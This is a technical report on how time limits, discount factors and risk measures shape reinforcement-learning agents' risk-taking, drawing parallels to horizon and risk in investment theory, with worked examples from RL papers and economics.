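Many training environments stop an episode after a set number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that end at that point from tasks in which the limit only helps the agent gather varied experience. It compares agents that see the time remaining, agents that do not, and agents that estimate the rewards they would have received after the cut-off.

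In their Last Moment task, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but traps it in a state that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. An agent that observes the remaining time waits until the last step and then jumps, for a total of 1. If the task then continued for another 50 steps, the principal's total would be −49. An agent that can't observe the remaining time does best by never jumping. An agent that estimates the later losses values the jump at 1 − γ/(1−γ), or −98 at γ = 0.99, so it should also not jump.

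In another of their tasks, Queue of Cars, a car has to move nine places to reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for reaching the exit.

One place from the exit, the best choice depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%. With two steps left, waiting first succeeds 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 90% of the time, and overtaking first 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 88%. So with two steps left, the agent should wait first, and overtake only if it is still there at the last step. Two places from the exit, it should overtake if three or fewer steps are left.

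Pardo and colleagues found that an agent that received the time left as an input learned to adapt its overtaking to it. Agents without this input learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position, and the mixtures differed between training runs. If an agent estimated value past the cut-off, its choice would depend only on γ. Overtaking would be worthwhile only below γ ≈ 0.857, so at γ = 0.99 the agent should always wait.

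Hiding the clock therefore doesn't reliably prevent risk-taking. To an agent that can't see the clock, the time limit looks like a random chance that the run ends at each step, which has the same effect as a lower γ. If the agent always plays safe in the late-loss task and training stops every episode after 50 steps, this apparent chance is 2% per step. Combined with γ = 0.99, it gives an effective γ of about 0.97, and at that value the agent prefers the risky option at every step. If training includes an estimate of the value beyond the limit, the effective γ returns to 0.99 and the agent chooses the safe option.

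The effect also appears in simulated robots. Pardo and colleagues trained a one-legged robot, Hopper, to move forward in episodes of 300 steps. When given the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. An agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps, but which estimated value beyond the cut-off, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

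If the principal's interest stops at T, the agent should see the time remaining, and the final dive is good performance. If the time limit is only a training convenience, the agent should estimate what would happen after the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues note that this works only if the estimates are reliable, which requires enough experience of the states where the cut-off occurs.

### Planners that move the horizon forward

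Engineers have long dealt with the same end effects in control problems. Many optimal plans over a fixed period have three parts: a short approach to an efficient steady state, a long stretch close to it, and a departure near the end. This is called the turnpike property, after a fast road that is worth a detour on a long journey. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) gives an example in which the optimal plan keeps the amount of money near 2.23 for most of the period and spends it all by the end.

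*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) describes receding-horizon control, in which the planner plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the beginning of the plan, and then plans the same number of steps ahead again. The end of the plan moves forward each time, so the planner never carries out the departure at the end, where it would have nothing left to lose.

This helps only if the planner looks far enough ahead. In the late-loss task, an undiscounted planner that looks 100 steps ahead plans to take risks only in the last 41 steps. The first step of its plan is therefore always safe, and it plays safe throughout. A planner that looks only 30 steps ahead always starts with the risky option. Moving its horizon forward makes it take at every step the gamble it would otherwise take only near the end, with the same outcomes as a low γ.

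A short look-ahead can still work if the planner adds a terminal cost, which is a value for the state in which each plan ends. *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* (2018) uses the turnpike property to construct this cost. Its method is for tasks with a real end date, so the last plan runs to that date and includes the departure from the turnpike.

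## Adding an explicit measure of risk to a discounted objective

The agents discussed so far maximised expected return, and γ or T changed which gambles they accepted. A designer who wants a cautious agent could instead train it to maximise an explicit risk measure, such as the entropic certainty equivalent of the return. This makes the agent averse to risk, but γ still affects which gambles it accepts. Discounting also weakens the aversion for later gambles, so the agent is careful about early gambles and almost indifferent to the spread of outcomes in late ones.

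### Caution that fades

Applied to the whole discounted return, the entropic objective is

−(1/β) · ln E[exp(−β(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …))]

Suppose the only uncertain reward is a gamble X that pays at step t. It enters the sum as γᵗX, and

−(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βγᵗX)] = γᵗ · { −(1/(βγᵗ)) · ln E[e^(−(βγᵗ)X)] }

The part in braces is the certainty equivalent of X for an agent with risk aversion βγᵗ. At γ = 0.99, this aversion falls to one hundredth of β after about 460 steps. The table shows what happens to an agent with β = 0.1 that faces an even chance of 100 or nothing:

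| Step at which the gamble pays | Risk aversion applied | Sure amount at that step that the agent likes equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 18.2 |
| 200 | 0.013 | 34.4 |
| 459 | 0.001 | 48.8 |

At step 0 the agent would accept a sure 7 to avoid the gamble, but when it plans for step 459, it would turn down a sure 48 to take it. For small β, the certainty equivalent is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Discounting shrinks a late reward's variance faster than its mean, so this variance penalty fades faster than the reward.

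Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, retell an example that Jaquette published in 1976. With γ = ½, an agent chooses between two gambles at every second step. Valued at the moment of choice, the bold gamble gives 0 or 4 at even odds, and the safer one gives 1 with probability 90% or 5 with probability 10%. An agent with risk aversion β = 1 values the bold gamble at 0.68 and the safer one at 1.10, so it starts with the safer one. Two steps later, discounting has reduced its effective risk aversion to ¼. Valued at that moment, the bold gamble is worth 1.52 and the safer one 1.26, so the agent takes the bold gamble from then on. A risk-neutral agent would take the bold gamble every time, so risk aversion changes only the first decision.

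### Restoring the caution

A designer could try to stop the fading by having the agent apply its full β to every new decision, as if it were the first. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) shows that such an agent can abandon its own plans.

In Osogami's example, a person has to choose between two possible bills. Bill X is a 30% chance of having to pay $1,000 in one year, and bill Y is a 10% chance of having to pay $2,000 in two years. The discount factor is 0.92 per year and β is 0.001 per dollar. Because these are costs, the certainty equivalent is the sure cost that the person finds equally bad:

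| Time of the decision | Bill X | Bill Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $373 | $367 | Y |
| Just before X falls due | $416 | $425 | X |

The person learns nothing new about either bill during the year, but the risk aversion they apply rises from 0.00092 to 0.001 for X and from 0.00085 to 0.00092 for Y. The increase counts more heavily against Y because its possible loss is larger. If the person instead multiplied β by 0.92 after the first year, Y would still be the better choice. A risk-neutral person also prefers Y on both dates.

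Economists call this kind of reversal time inconsistency. A designer who applies the entropic measure to a discounted return therefore has to choose between an agent that keeps to its original plan and becomes less cautious over time, and one that restores its caution at every step but may reverse decisions merely because time has passed.

Osogami traces the problem to a lack of positive homogeneity, which means that doubling every outcome doubles the measured risk. The entropic measure doesn't have this property, so multiplying all outcomes by a discount weight can change how it ranks them. Without discounting, the entropic measure is time-consistent.

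### Measuring risk at every step

One remedy is to apply the risk measure recursively. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) − (γ/β) · ln E e^(−βV(s′))]

At every step, the agent replaces the uncertain value of the next state with its certainty equivalent, discounts that amount and adds the immediate reward, using the same β each time. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that, under mild conditions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the agent has no reason to change its plans. In Jaquette's example, the recursive agent always takes the safer gamble.

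This method can also express a preference that no risk-averse utility function can express when applied to each step separately. Osogami compares paying $1,000 once with a 4.75% chance of paying $1,000 a day for 20 days. The second option costs $950 on average but can cost $20,000. A sum of daily utilities always favours the second option, however risk-averse the utility function is, because the sum ignores correlation between days. With a daily γ of 0.99, a recursive CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes puts the cost of the second option at about $17,300, so the agent prefers to pay $1,000 once.

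The agent's caution now depends on when it learns a result, though. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, if the agent learns the result of the even chance of 100 or nothing when the gamble pays at step 100, it values the gamble at 0.366 · 6.9 = 2.5 today, so the delay hasn't reduced its risk aversion. If it learns the result after one step but the payment still comes at step 100, the gamble is worth 6.6, because the agent then risks only a future payment already discounted to 37. The agent would give up about 4 in immediate reward to learn the result early, even if it couldn't act on the information.

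Recursive measures are also harder to interpret. Osogami describes a route that takes 10 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic, which occurs 10% of the time, it takes from 20 to 80 minutes, with all times equally likely. The worst half of all trips takes 18 minutes on average. A traveller who will learn the traffic conditions just before leaving can instead calculate the figure recursively. The worst half of trips averages 10 minutes in normal traffic and 65 in busy traffic. When these two results are weighted by how often each condition occurs, their worst half averages 21 minutes. Each additional stage of uncertainty can add pessimism, so the designer can't read the final number as the average of the worst half of runs.

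*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) treats the recursive and whole-return versions as different modelling choices. An agent that controls the risk of the whole return may still visit dangerous states if the overall risk is acceptable. A recursive agent has a reason to avoid them at every step, so it can be too cautious for some tasks.

They also prove that recursive caution can take a very large number of samples to learn. With rewards between 0 and 1, and for a fixed β and accuracy, the number needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to e^(|β|/(1−γ)). At β = 0.1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this lower bound by about 8,100, compared with 1,000 for a risk-neutral agent. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by another 10³⁹, compared with another 1,000 for the risk-neutral agent. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted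 Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* finds the same exponential growth when the agent learns from a fixed dataset.

These are worst cases, and an ordinary task may be much easier. But they give the designer a reason to lower β whenever γ goes up, which would link patience and risk aversion again even though the objective has a separate parameter for each.

### Measuring the whole return once

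The other remedy applies the risk measure once, to the whole return, and gives the agent enough information to follow its original plan. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz explain that the state must include the discounted reward accumulated so far and the current discount weight. For the entropic measure, the weight is enough, because past rewards shift the value of all options equally. CVaR also requires the accumulated reward, because it affects how close the run is to being among the worst.

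Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, keep track of past rewards with a single number called the stock. After each reward r, the stock c changes to (c + r)/γ. If Gₜ is the discounted return still to come at step t, then

c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ)

The agent can therefore control the distribution of the original return by controlling the distribution of cₜ + Gₜ. It doesn't need to know the time if multiplying all outcomes by the same factor leaves its ranking of them unchanged, as with CVaR. The entropic measure doesn't meet this condition, so an agent that uses it must also track the time. The method works in at least one video game, Pong, where a single trained agent achieved a range of scores depending on the target the experimenters set through the stock.

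The same equation shows that the agent has little control over its discounted return late in a run, because after t steps it can affect only the term γᵗGₜ. Suppose a task lasts 1,000 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Halfway through, the agent can change its discounted return by at most 0.65, out of a possible 100. The principal, who counts every reward in full, still has up to 500 out of 1,000 to gain. Moghimi and colleagues cite a warning from Ávila Pires and colleagues that discounting can leave an agent unable to alter its return distribution over long timescales. An agent could give its discounted return exactly the intended distribution and still leave the principal's rewards from the second half of the task to chance.

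### When caution runs out

Moghimi and colleagues prove that an agent's risk attitude also fades under measures other than the entropic one. Their lemma covers agents that apply a smooth, strictly increasing utility function f to the whole return, provided that rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. As time passes, such an agent comes to rank its actions as a risk-neutral agent would.

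To see why, let A be the discounted reward already earned by step t and B the discounted reward still to come. Then

f(A + B) = f(A) + f′(A) · B + error

where the error is at most a constant times B². The size of B is at most the largest reward times Dₜ, the sum of the remaining discount weights. At γ = 0.99, Dₜ = 100 · 0.99ᵗ. As Dₜ shrinks, the error shrinks faster than B, so the agent's choice comes to depend only on the mean of B. Any smooth utility function is nearly a straight line over a short enough stretch.

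Moghimi and colleagues also calculate how much an agent can lose by dropping its caution altogether at some step T′. For the entropic measure, with rewards that vary within a range Δ, its certainty equivalent falls by at most

βΔ²D² / 8

where D is the sum of the discount weights from T′ onwards. They use the switch only as a tool for analysis and don't recommend it in practice. With β = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum loss is 16.7 for a switch at step 100, 2.2 at step 200 and 0.3 at step 300. In a 1,000-step task, the agent could therefore ignore risk for the last 700 steps and lose at most 0.3 by its own measure. The loss is so small because the objective gives those steps little weight, even though the principal may care about them as much as any others.

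The lemma doesn't cover CVaR, whose utility function has a kink. Moghimi and colleagues show that if rewards are positive, an agent that maximises a mixture of the mean and CVaR becomes exactly risk-neutral once it has accumulated enough to absorb any later loss. An agent that maximises CVaR alone instead becomes indifferent once its return can no longer fall into the bad range. All its actions then get the same score, so the agent can't learn which to prefer. Moghimi and colleagues therefore recommend always giving the mean a small weight.

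### Agents that never stop

Fading caution is a particular problem in continual learning, where agents run indefinitely and have to adapt to new conditions. Rojas and Lee (2025) argue in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that neither remedy suits these agents. They require that an agent can assess risk with finite memory, and that new observations can keep changing its assessments and behaviour forever. In their view, a measure of the whole return fails because it either needs unlimited memory or ignores everything after some date. They argue that a recursive measure fails because time consistency prevents later observations from changing which of two outcomes the agent considers riskier.

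The second argument is too strong. Time consistency only requires that if one option will look at least as good as another whatever the agent learns tomorrow, it must also look at least as good today. New information can still reverse the ranking. The first argument also omits the fact that a running total like the stock can stand in for a long history. But the lemma by Moghimi and colleagues supports the conclusion in a different way, because late observations have almost no effect on the measured risk of the whole return under discounting.

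Rojas and Lee propose dropping the discount factor and applying the risk measure to the rewards of single steps, averaged over the long run. They tested the idea with CVaR in a small task where the agent chooses between two states with different reward distributions. When they gradually changed the agent from risk-neutral to risk-averse, it correctly moved from one state to the other. In a second test, the reward distributions changed, and the agent kept finding the state with the better CVaR.

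This removes the fading, but the measure now doesn't account for how rewards combine over a run. It gives the same score to a 0-or-1 reward whether the environment redraws it at every step or mostly keeps it from one step to the next, although only the persistent reward often gives a 100-step run a total reward of zero. Rojas and Lee's measure therefore suits a principal who cares about bad steps, but one who cares about bad months or bad projects needs a measure that covers longer stretches.

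### Six targets, six plans

A designer can also change the shape of the discount function. In the grid example by Moghimi and colleagues, the agent chooses among six targets, the last of which pays 40 or 30 at step 11. They combined three levels of risk aversion with two discount functions, γᵗ with γ = 0.8 and the hyperbolic function 1/(1+t), which could represent an unknown hazard. Each of the six combinations has a different best target:

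| Risk aversion | Exponential discounting | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 or 0 at step 3 | 40 or 0 at step 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 40 or 10 at step 5 | 70 or 20 at step 9 |
| β = 1.5 | Sure 20 at step 7 | 40 or 30 at step 11 |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target and both risk-averse agents choose later ones. Compared with exponential discounting at γ = 0.8, it discounts more steeply over the first three steps and less steeply after the fourth. Waiting from step 1 to step 3 reduces a reward's value by 50% under hyperbolic discounting and 36% under exponential discounting. For the risk-neutral agent, this is enough to make the near gamble, with a mean of 20, better than the gamble at step 3, with a mean of 35. The risk-averse agents place little value on either gamble because both can yield nothing. They choose among later targets, where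 waiting reduces value less under hyperbolic discounting. Going from step 5 to step 9 reduces it by 40%, compared with 59% under exponential discounting.

Moghimi and colleagues describe the choices in each column as progressively less risky, which is true of the discounted rewards. But a higher β doesn't guarantee a narrower range of achieved outcomes. In the hyperbolic column, the gap between the principal's good and bad outcomes widens from 40 to 50 as β rises from 0 to 0.5, then narrows to 10. The agent reduces the spread of its discounted return by choosing a gamble so far away that discounting leaves little of its spread. The principal does benefit from this change, because the good outcome rises from 40 to 70 and the bad one from 0 to 20.

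A hyperbolic agent also needs to track time to follow its original plan. Fedus and colleagues' agent effectively restarts its discount function at every step, so it can keep putting off a wait that it had planned. Moghimi and colleagues trained a version that keeps to the schedule set at the start. After 40 million frames of training, it scored higher than the restarting version in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. Giving the restarting agent the time as an input didn't close the gap.

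### An investor with two goals

Moghimi and colleagues also tested their method on an investment problem. The agent starts with 100 and chooses among 15 portfolios, from mostly bonds to mostly shares. Halfway through it can buy one goal for 100, and at the end it can buy another for 150. Its reward is the utility of the goals it buys. When both are worth 1,000, the risk-neutral agent buys the early goal whenever it can afford to, under every discount function. The following results are for a late goal worth 2,000, with 30 investment periods:

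| Agent | Discounting | Buys early goal | Buys late goal | Mean total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | None | 23% | 74% | 1,702 |
| Risk-neutral | γ = 0.99 | 28% | 70% | 1,670 |
| Risk-neutral | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 44% | 59% | 1,612 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | None | 89% | 6% | 1,014 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 84% | 9% | 1,015 |

Hyperbolic discounting almost doubles how often the risk-neutral agent buys the early goal, but the choice of discounting makes no clear difference for the risk-averse agent. The gap between 89% and 84% is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and each figure comes from only three training runs. The risk-averse agent invests conservatively and secures the early goal as soon as it can, so discounting has little effect on its behavior.

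In the undiscounted rows, adding caution alone raises purchases of the early goal from 23% to 89%. An observer who saw only the purchases might conclude that the agent had become impatient. This is the reverse of the confusion in the late-gain task, where impatience looked like caution.

The effect of hyperbolic discounting also depends on the number of periods. With 10 periods instead of 30, it raises the risk-neutral agent's purchases of the early goal only from 24% to 28%. Moghimi and colleagues adjusted the portfolio returns so that 10 long periods and 30 short ones offer comparable investments, but they kept the same discounting per period. Relative to an early goal worth 1,000, the late goal is therefore worth about 1,670 with 10 periods and 1,400 with 30. Dividing a task into smaller steps without adjusting the discount function makes the agent less patient.

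### Setting patience and risk aversion separately

Economists have their own method for separating attitudes to time and risk. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed it in 1989 from earlier work by David Kreps and Evan Porteus. In the form that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give, with this report's γ for the discount factor, the value of the future from one step onwards is

V = [(1−γ) · r^(1−ρ) + γ · C^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ))

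where r is the current reward and C is the certainty equivalent of the next step's value V′:

C = (E[V′^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α))

γ sets patience, α sets risk aversion, and ρ sets how much the person dislikes uneven rewards over time. If α = ρ, the formula gives the same choices as ordinary discounted expected utility, which uses one parameter for both dislikes.

A two-step example with γ = ½ shows the difference. One option pays 90 now and 10 later, both for certain. The other pays 50 now, then 90 or 10 at even odds. The table shows the constant amount at both steps that the person would like equally:

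| Parameters | 90, then 10 | 50, then 90 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| α = ½, ρ = ½ | 40 | 44.9 |
| α = 2, ρ = ½ | 40 | 32 |
| α = 2, ρ = 2 | 18 | 26.5 |

Raising α alone makes the gamble less attractive and leaves the value of the certain option at 40. In the standard model, α and ρ have to rise together. Raising both lowers the value of the certain option to 18, even though it involves no risk, and the person still prefers the gamble.

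An agent's objective is usually a sum of rewards, which corresponds to ρ = 0. The formula then reduces to the immediate reward plus a discounted certainty equivalent, apart from the constant factor 1−γ on the reward. This is the recursive remedy with a power function in place of the entropic measure's exponential. Designers who use recursive risk measures therefore already have the part of Epstein–Zin preferences they are most likely to need. The full formula makes sense if the principal wants steady results over time, but it requires positive rewards, so it can't handle ordinary penalties without adjustment.

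The known drawbacks also carry over. When α is greater than ρ, the agent will give up reward to get news early, even if it can't use the news, and common parameter choices violate stochastic impatience. A more risk-averse agent isn't always more careful. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite work by Antoine Bommier and François Le Grand on people who save against an uncertain income. Greater risk aversion always led to more saving with the recursive entropic measure, but not always with Epstein–Zin preferences.

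An observer also may not be able to tell patience from risk aversion, even when each has its own parameter. In a model of household saving by Yulei Luo and Eric Young, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also describe, an observer with data on consumption and saving cannot tell a change in risk sensitivity from a change in the discount factor.

For a task with a known end date, the designer can avoid most of these complications by setting γ = 1 and using the entropic measure. The recursive and whole-return versions then give the same result. The agent's risk aversion doesn't fade, its plans stay consistent, and it gains nothing from news it can't act on. The drawbacks are noisier learning and the incentives that a fixed end date creates.

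## Horizon and risk-taking in investment theory

Economists have shown that, for a large class of investors, a longer horizon does not by itself justify taking more risk. Financial advisers often tell young savers to hold more shares than older ones, on the grounds that good and bad years cancel out over time. This argument fails for those investors, although other facts about a saver's life can lead to the same advice.

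### A hundred coin flips

The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), describes offering colleagues a coin bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because the $100 loss would feel larger than the $200 gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. The colleague reasoned that the law of averages would make a gain almost certain over 100 flips.

| Number of bets | Chance of losing money | Largest possible loss | Mean gain | Standard deviation |
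|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $100 | $50 | $150 |
| 10 | 17% | $1,000 | $500 | $474 |
| 100 | 0.04% | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1,500 |

The colleague was right that repeating the bet makes an overall loss less likely, but each extra bet also raises the largest possible loss and the standard deviation of the total. The standard deviation shrinks only relative to the mean, as it did for independent rewards.

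Samuelson proved that a person who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to should also refuse the whole sequence. Whatever happened in the first 99 flips, this person would rather skip the last one, so committing to 100 flips is worse than committing to 99. By the same reasoning, 99 is worse than 98, and so on down to none.

An agent that applies the entropic risk measure to its total winnings meets this condition, because its risk aversion doesn't depend on its wealth. It refuses the bet if β is above about 0.0048 per dollar. At β = 0.006, one bet is worth about −$10 to the agent and 100 bets are worth −$997.

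Many people don't meet the condition. Someone might refuse the bet today but accept it if they were $5,000 richer, and Samuelson acknowledges in a footnote that such a person could reasonably accept a long sequence. Ross (1999) argues in *Adding Risks* that accepting long sequences of good bets is "quite usual" for people who maximise expected utility. In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) describes examples by Ross and others in which such people accept many gambles together that they would reject one at a time. So the colleague's choice may not have been a mistake, but the small chance of a loss was not enough to justify it.

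Samuelson thought that the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Together, these have the same mean gain as one full-size bet, $50, but a standard deviation of $15 instead of $150. Similarly, an insurance company that insures twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, whereas selling half of the company to new owners reduces the risk that each owner bears.

### The constant risky share

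Savings compound, unlike the gains and losses from coin bets of a fixed size, which add up. Merton (1969) worked out in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty* how an investor should divide savings between a safe asset and a risky one while also deciding how much to spend. Samuelson solved a similar problem in a companion paper.

Their main result assumes that returns in different periods are independent and that the investor has constant relative risk aversion. Such an investor's willingness to risk a given percentage of their wealth doesn't depend on how rich they are. In Merton's model, the best share of wealth to hold in the risky asset is then

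(μ − r) / (Aσ²)

where μ is the risky asset's expected yearly return, r is the safe return, σ is the standard deviation of the risky return and A is the investor's relative risk aversion. With μ = 7%, r = 3%, σ = 20% and A = 2, the investor should hold 50% in the risky asset, whether the horizon is one year, 30 years or endless.

The investor's discount rate doesn't appear in the formula either; it affects only spending. An investor with logarithmic utility (A = 1) and no end date spends a share of wealth each year equal to the discount rate. An investor with a 2% annual discount rate spends 2% of wealth a year and one with a 10% rate spends 10%, but both hold the same portfolio.

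To see why the horizon drops out, take an investor who cares only about final wealth. That wealth is the starting amount W₀ multiplied by one growth factor R for each period. Apart from a constant, utility is final wealth raised to the power 1−A. If the growth factors are independent, then

E[W^(1−A)] = W₀^(1−A) · E[R₁^(1−A)] · E[R₂^(1−A)] · …

Each period contributes its own term, and the same risky share is best for every term, so adding periods does not change that share.

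The next table compares holding only shares with holding only the safe asset, using the same returns and continuous compounding:

| Years | Chance that shares end up behind | Minimum shortfall in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 36% |
| 10 | 38% | 72% |
| 30 | 29% | 86% |

The advisers rely on the falling chance in the middle column and ignore the growing shortfall. For an investor with A = 2, the two effects cancel exactly, so holding only shares is as good as holding only the safe asset at every horizon.

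### When the horizon does matter

Dropping either of Merton's assumptions can make the horizon matter again.

Returns may be partly predictable. If good years tend to follow bad ones, losses partly reverse, and shares are relatively safer over long periods. For example, with a correlation of −0.2 between one year's return and the next, the variance over two years is 1.6 times the one-year variance instead of twice. An investor with A above 1 should then usually hold more shares when the horizon is longer. Uncertainty about the average return makes shares relatively riskier over long periods, because an error in the estimated average affects every year. A standard error of two percentage points in that estimate adds 30% to the variance of a 30-year return but only 1% to that of a one-year return.

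Future wages also affect how much a saver should hold in shares, because safe wages resemble a safe asset that the saver already owns. Suppose a saver has 100 in savings and future wages worth 80 today, and wants half of the total in shares. The saver should then put 90 of the savings in shares. Near retirement, with savings of 100 and remaining wages worth 20, the amount in shares should be 60. The encyclopedia article *Intertemporal portfolio choice* adds that young people can make up for bad returns by working more later, while older people have less time to do so. However, wages that rise and fall with the stock market are not a substitute for a safe asset.

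When an investor must guarantee a minimum level of wealth or income, a longer horizon can either increase or decrease the amount they hold in shares. Suppose that an investor with 100 must have at least 50 at retirement, sets aside enough of the safe asset to guarantee it, and puts half of the rest in shares. Guaranteeing 50 in 30 years costs about 20 today, so the investor puts 40 in shares. Guaranteeing it in one year costs 48.5, so the investor puts only 26 in shares. If the investor instead needs 3 every year, a longer horizon means more payments to guarantee, so the investor can hold 20 in shares with 30 years to go, but 49 with one year to go.

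### Compounding and the Kelly rule

Compounding can make the mean outcome much higher than the typical one. Suppose an agent stakes all its wealth each round on a bet that multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5% per round. But a win and a loss multiply wealth by 1.5 · 0.6 = 0.9, so median wealth shrinks by about 5% per round. If the agent starts with 1, then after 100 rounds its mean wealth is about 131 and its median wealth is about 0.005. Only about 1% of runs end above the mean.

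The agent can do much better in a typical run by staking only part of its wealth. If it stakes a fraction f, its wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.5f or 1 − 0.4f:

| Share of wealth staked each round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 | 1.86 | 69% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 1 | 46% |
| 100% | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |

The 25% stake follows the Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. The rule is to stake the fraction f of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Here that means maximising ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = 0.25 and the highest long-run growth rate.

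As the number of rounds grows, the probability that a Kelly bettor is ahead of someone who always stakes a different share of their wealth approaches 1. Some investors have concluded that everyone with a long enough horizon should follow the Kelly rule. Samuelson objected that a strategy almost certain to finish ahead may not have the highest expected utility, just as the near-certain gain from 100 coin flips was not enough to determine whether to accept them.

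In 1963 Samuelson had already found a flaw in the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave a person better off. Suppose bet X wins 1 with probability 51% and loses 100 otherwise, while bet Z loses 1 with probability 51% and wins 100 otherwise. X beats doing nothing 51% of the time, and doing nothing beats Z 51% of the time. But if the bets are independent, Z beats X 74% of the time, so the rule ranks the three options in a circle.

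The Kelly rule doesn't produce such circles, because it is equivalent to maximising logarithmic utility, but it doesn't suit investors with other utility functions. An investor with A = 2 does best by staking about 12.5%. Over 100 rounds, this investor values that stake as much as a sure gain of 36%, but values the Kelly stake exactly as much as not betting, whether for one round or 100. An investor who cares only about mean wealth should stake everything, however long the horizon.

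### One discount rate for time and risk

Companies usually allow for risk instead by discounting a future payment's expected amount at a rate higher than the risk-free rate. This combines patience and risk aversion in a single number, much as lowering γ does when a designer uses it to make an agent allow for uncertainty.

Robichek and Myers (1966), in *Conceptual Problems in the Use of Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates*, explain what this practice assumes. Let r be the safe rate and k the risky one. Discounting an expected payment at k for t years gives the same value as first replacing it with a smaller certain payment and then discounting that at r. The certain payment, as a share of the expected one, is

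((1 + r) / (1 + k))ᵗ

With a safe rate of 3% and a risky rate of 10%, this share is 0.94 after one year, 0.52 after 10 years and 0.14 after 30. The company therefore treats an expected payment of 100 in 30 years as equal to a certain payment of 14 on the same date. That makes sense only if uncertainty accumulates at a constant rate.

Halliwell, in *The Conditional Validity of Risk-Adjusted Discounting*, quotes their conclusion that a single rate is accurate if uncertainty resolves steadily, but not necessarily otherwise. Halliwell adds that an asset's price should grow at the safe rate while nobody learns anything new about its payment. Suppose a company will find out within a year whether a project works, and the project pays an expected 100 in 30 years. The company should apply the risk adjustment of 0.94 once, for the risky year, and discount all 30 years at the safe rate, for a present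 value of 38.6. Discounting at 10% throughout gives 5.7, so the company could reject a good long-term project because of a risk that lasts only a year.

Using too high a discount rate for future costs is dangerous because it understates them. An expected cost of 100 in 30 years has a present value of 41 at the safe rate, and a company that dislikes uncertainty about the cost should count it as more than 41. Discounting at 10% instead reduces it to 5.7. The same problem occurred in the late-loss task, where a lower γ made the agent accept a risk that it would have rejected with a higher γ.

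Halliwell points out that Myers later co-wrote a standard finance textbook that recommends discounting expected payoffs at the rate of return on an equivalent investment. A single rate can still be adequate for a company whose risks build up steadily, but the company has to check this for each project.

### How often investors look

Investors with the same horizon can also differ in how often they count their gains and losses. In 1995 Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler proposed that shares had historically earned so much more than bonds because investors feel losses more strongly than gains and check their portfolios so often that they see many losses. They called this combination myopic loss aversion. They estimated that investors who evaluated their portfolios about once a year would find shares and bonds about equally attractive.

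Suppose, for example, that a person offered Samuelson's bet counts a loss 2.5 times as much as an equal gain. One flip is worth ½ · 200 − ½ · 250 = −25, so the person refuses. If they count only the total after two flips, the two flips are worth ¼ · 400 + ½ · 100 − ¼ · 500 = 25, so they accept. If they count the result after each flip, the two flips are worth −50. Accepting the two flips doesn't contradict Samuelson's theorem, because a person who measures losses from the starting point would accept a single flip once they were at least $100 ahead.

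In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*, Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997) asked participants to divide money between two funds whose returns they learned about from experience. Participants saw results every simulated month, year or five years, depending on their group. Those who saw results most often took the least risk and earned the least. Participants also took more risk when the experimenters raised all payoffs enough to eliminate losses, which supports loss aversion as the cause.

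Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters published a simpler test in the same year. In each of nine rounds, participants receive new money and decide how much to invest. The investment gains 250% with probability one third and otherwise loses everything. One group decides and sees the result every round, while the other makes one decision for every three rounds. A single investment loses money 67% of the time, but three equal ones lose money overall only 30% of the time. Someone who weighs losses between 1.25 and 1.56 times as heavily as gains would therefore reject one round but accept three. Participants who decided less often invested more, as the theory predicts.

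Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters (2003), in *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, found that the effect persists when participants trade in a market. Risky assets sold for significantly higher prices when participants received less frequent feedback and could change their portfolios less often.

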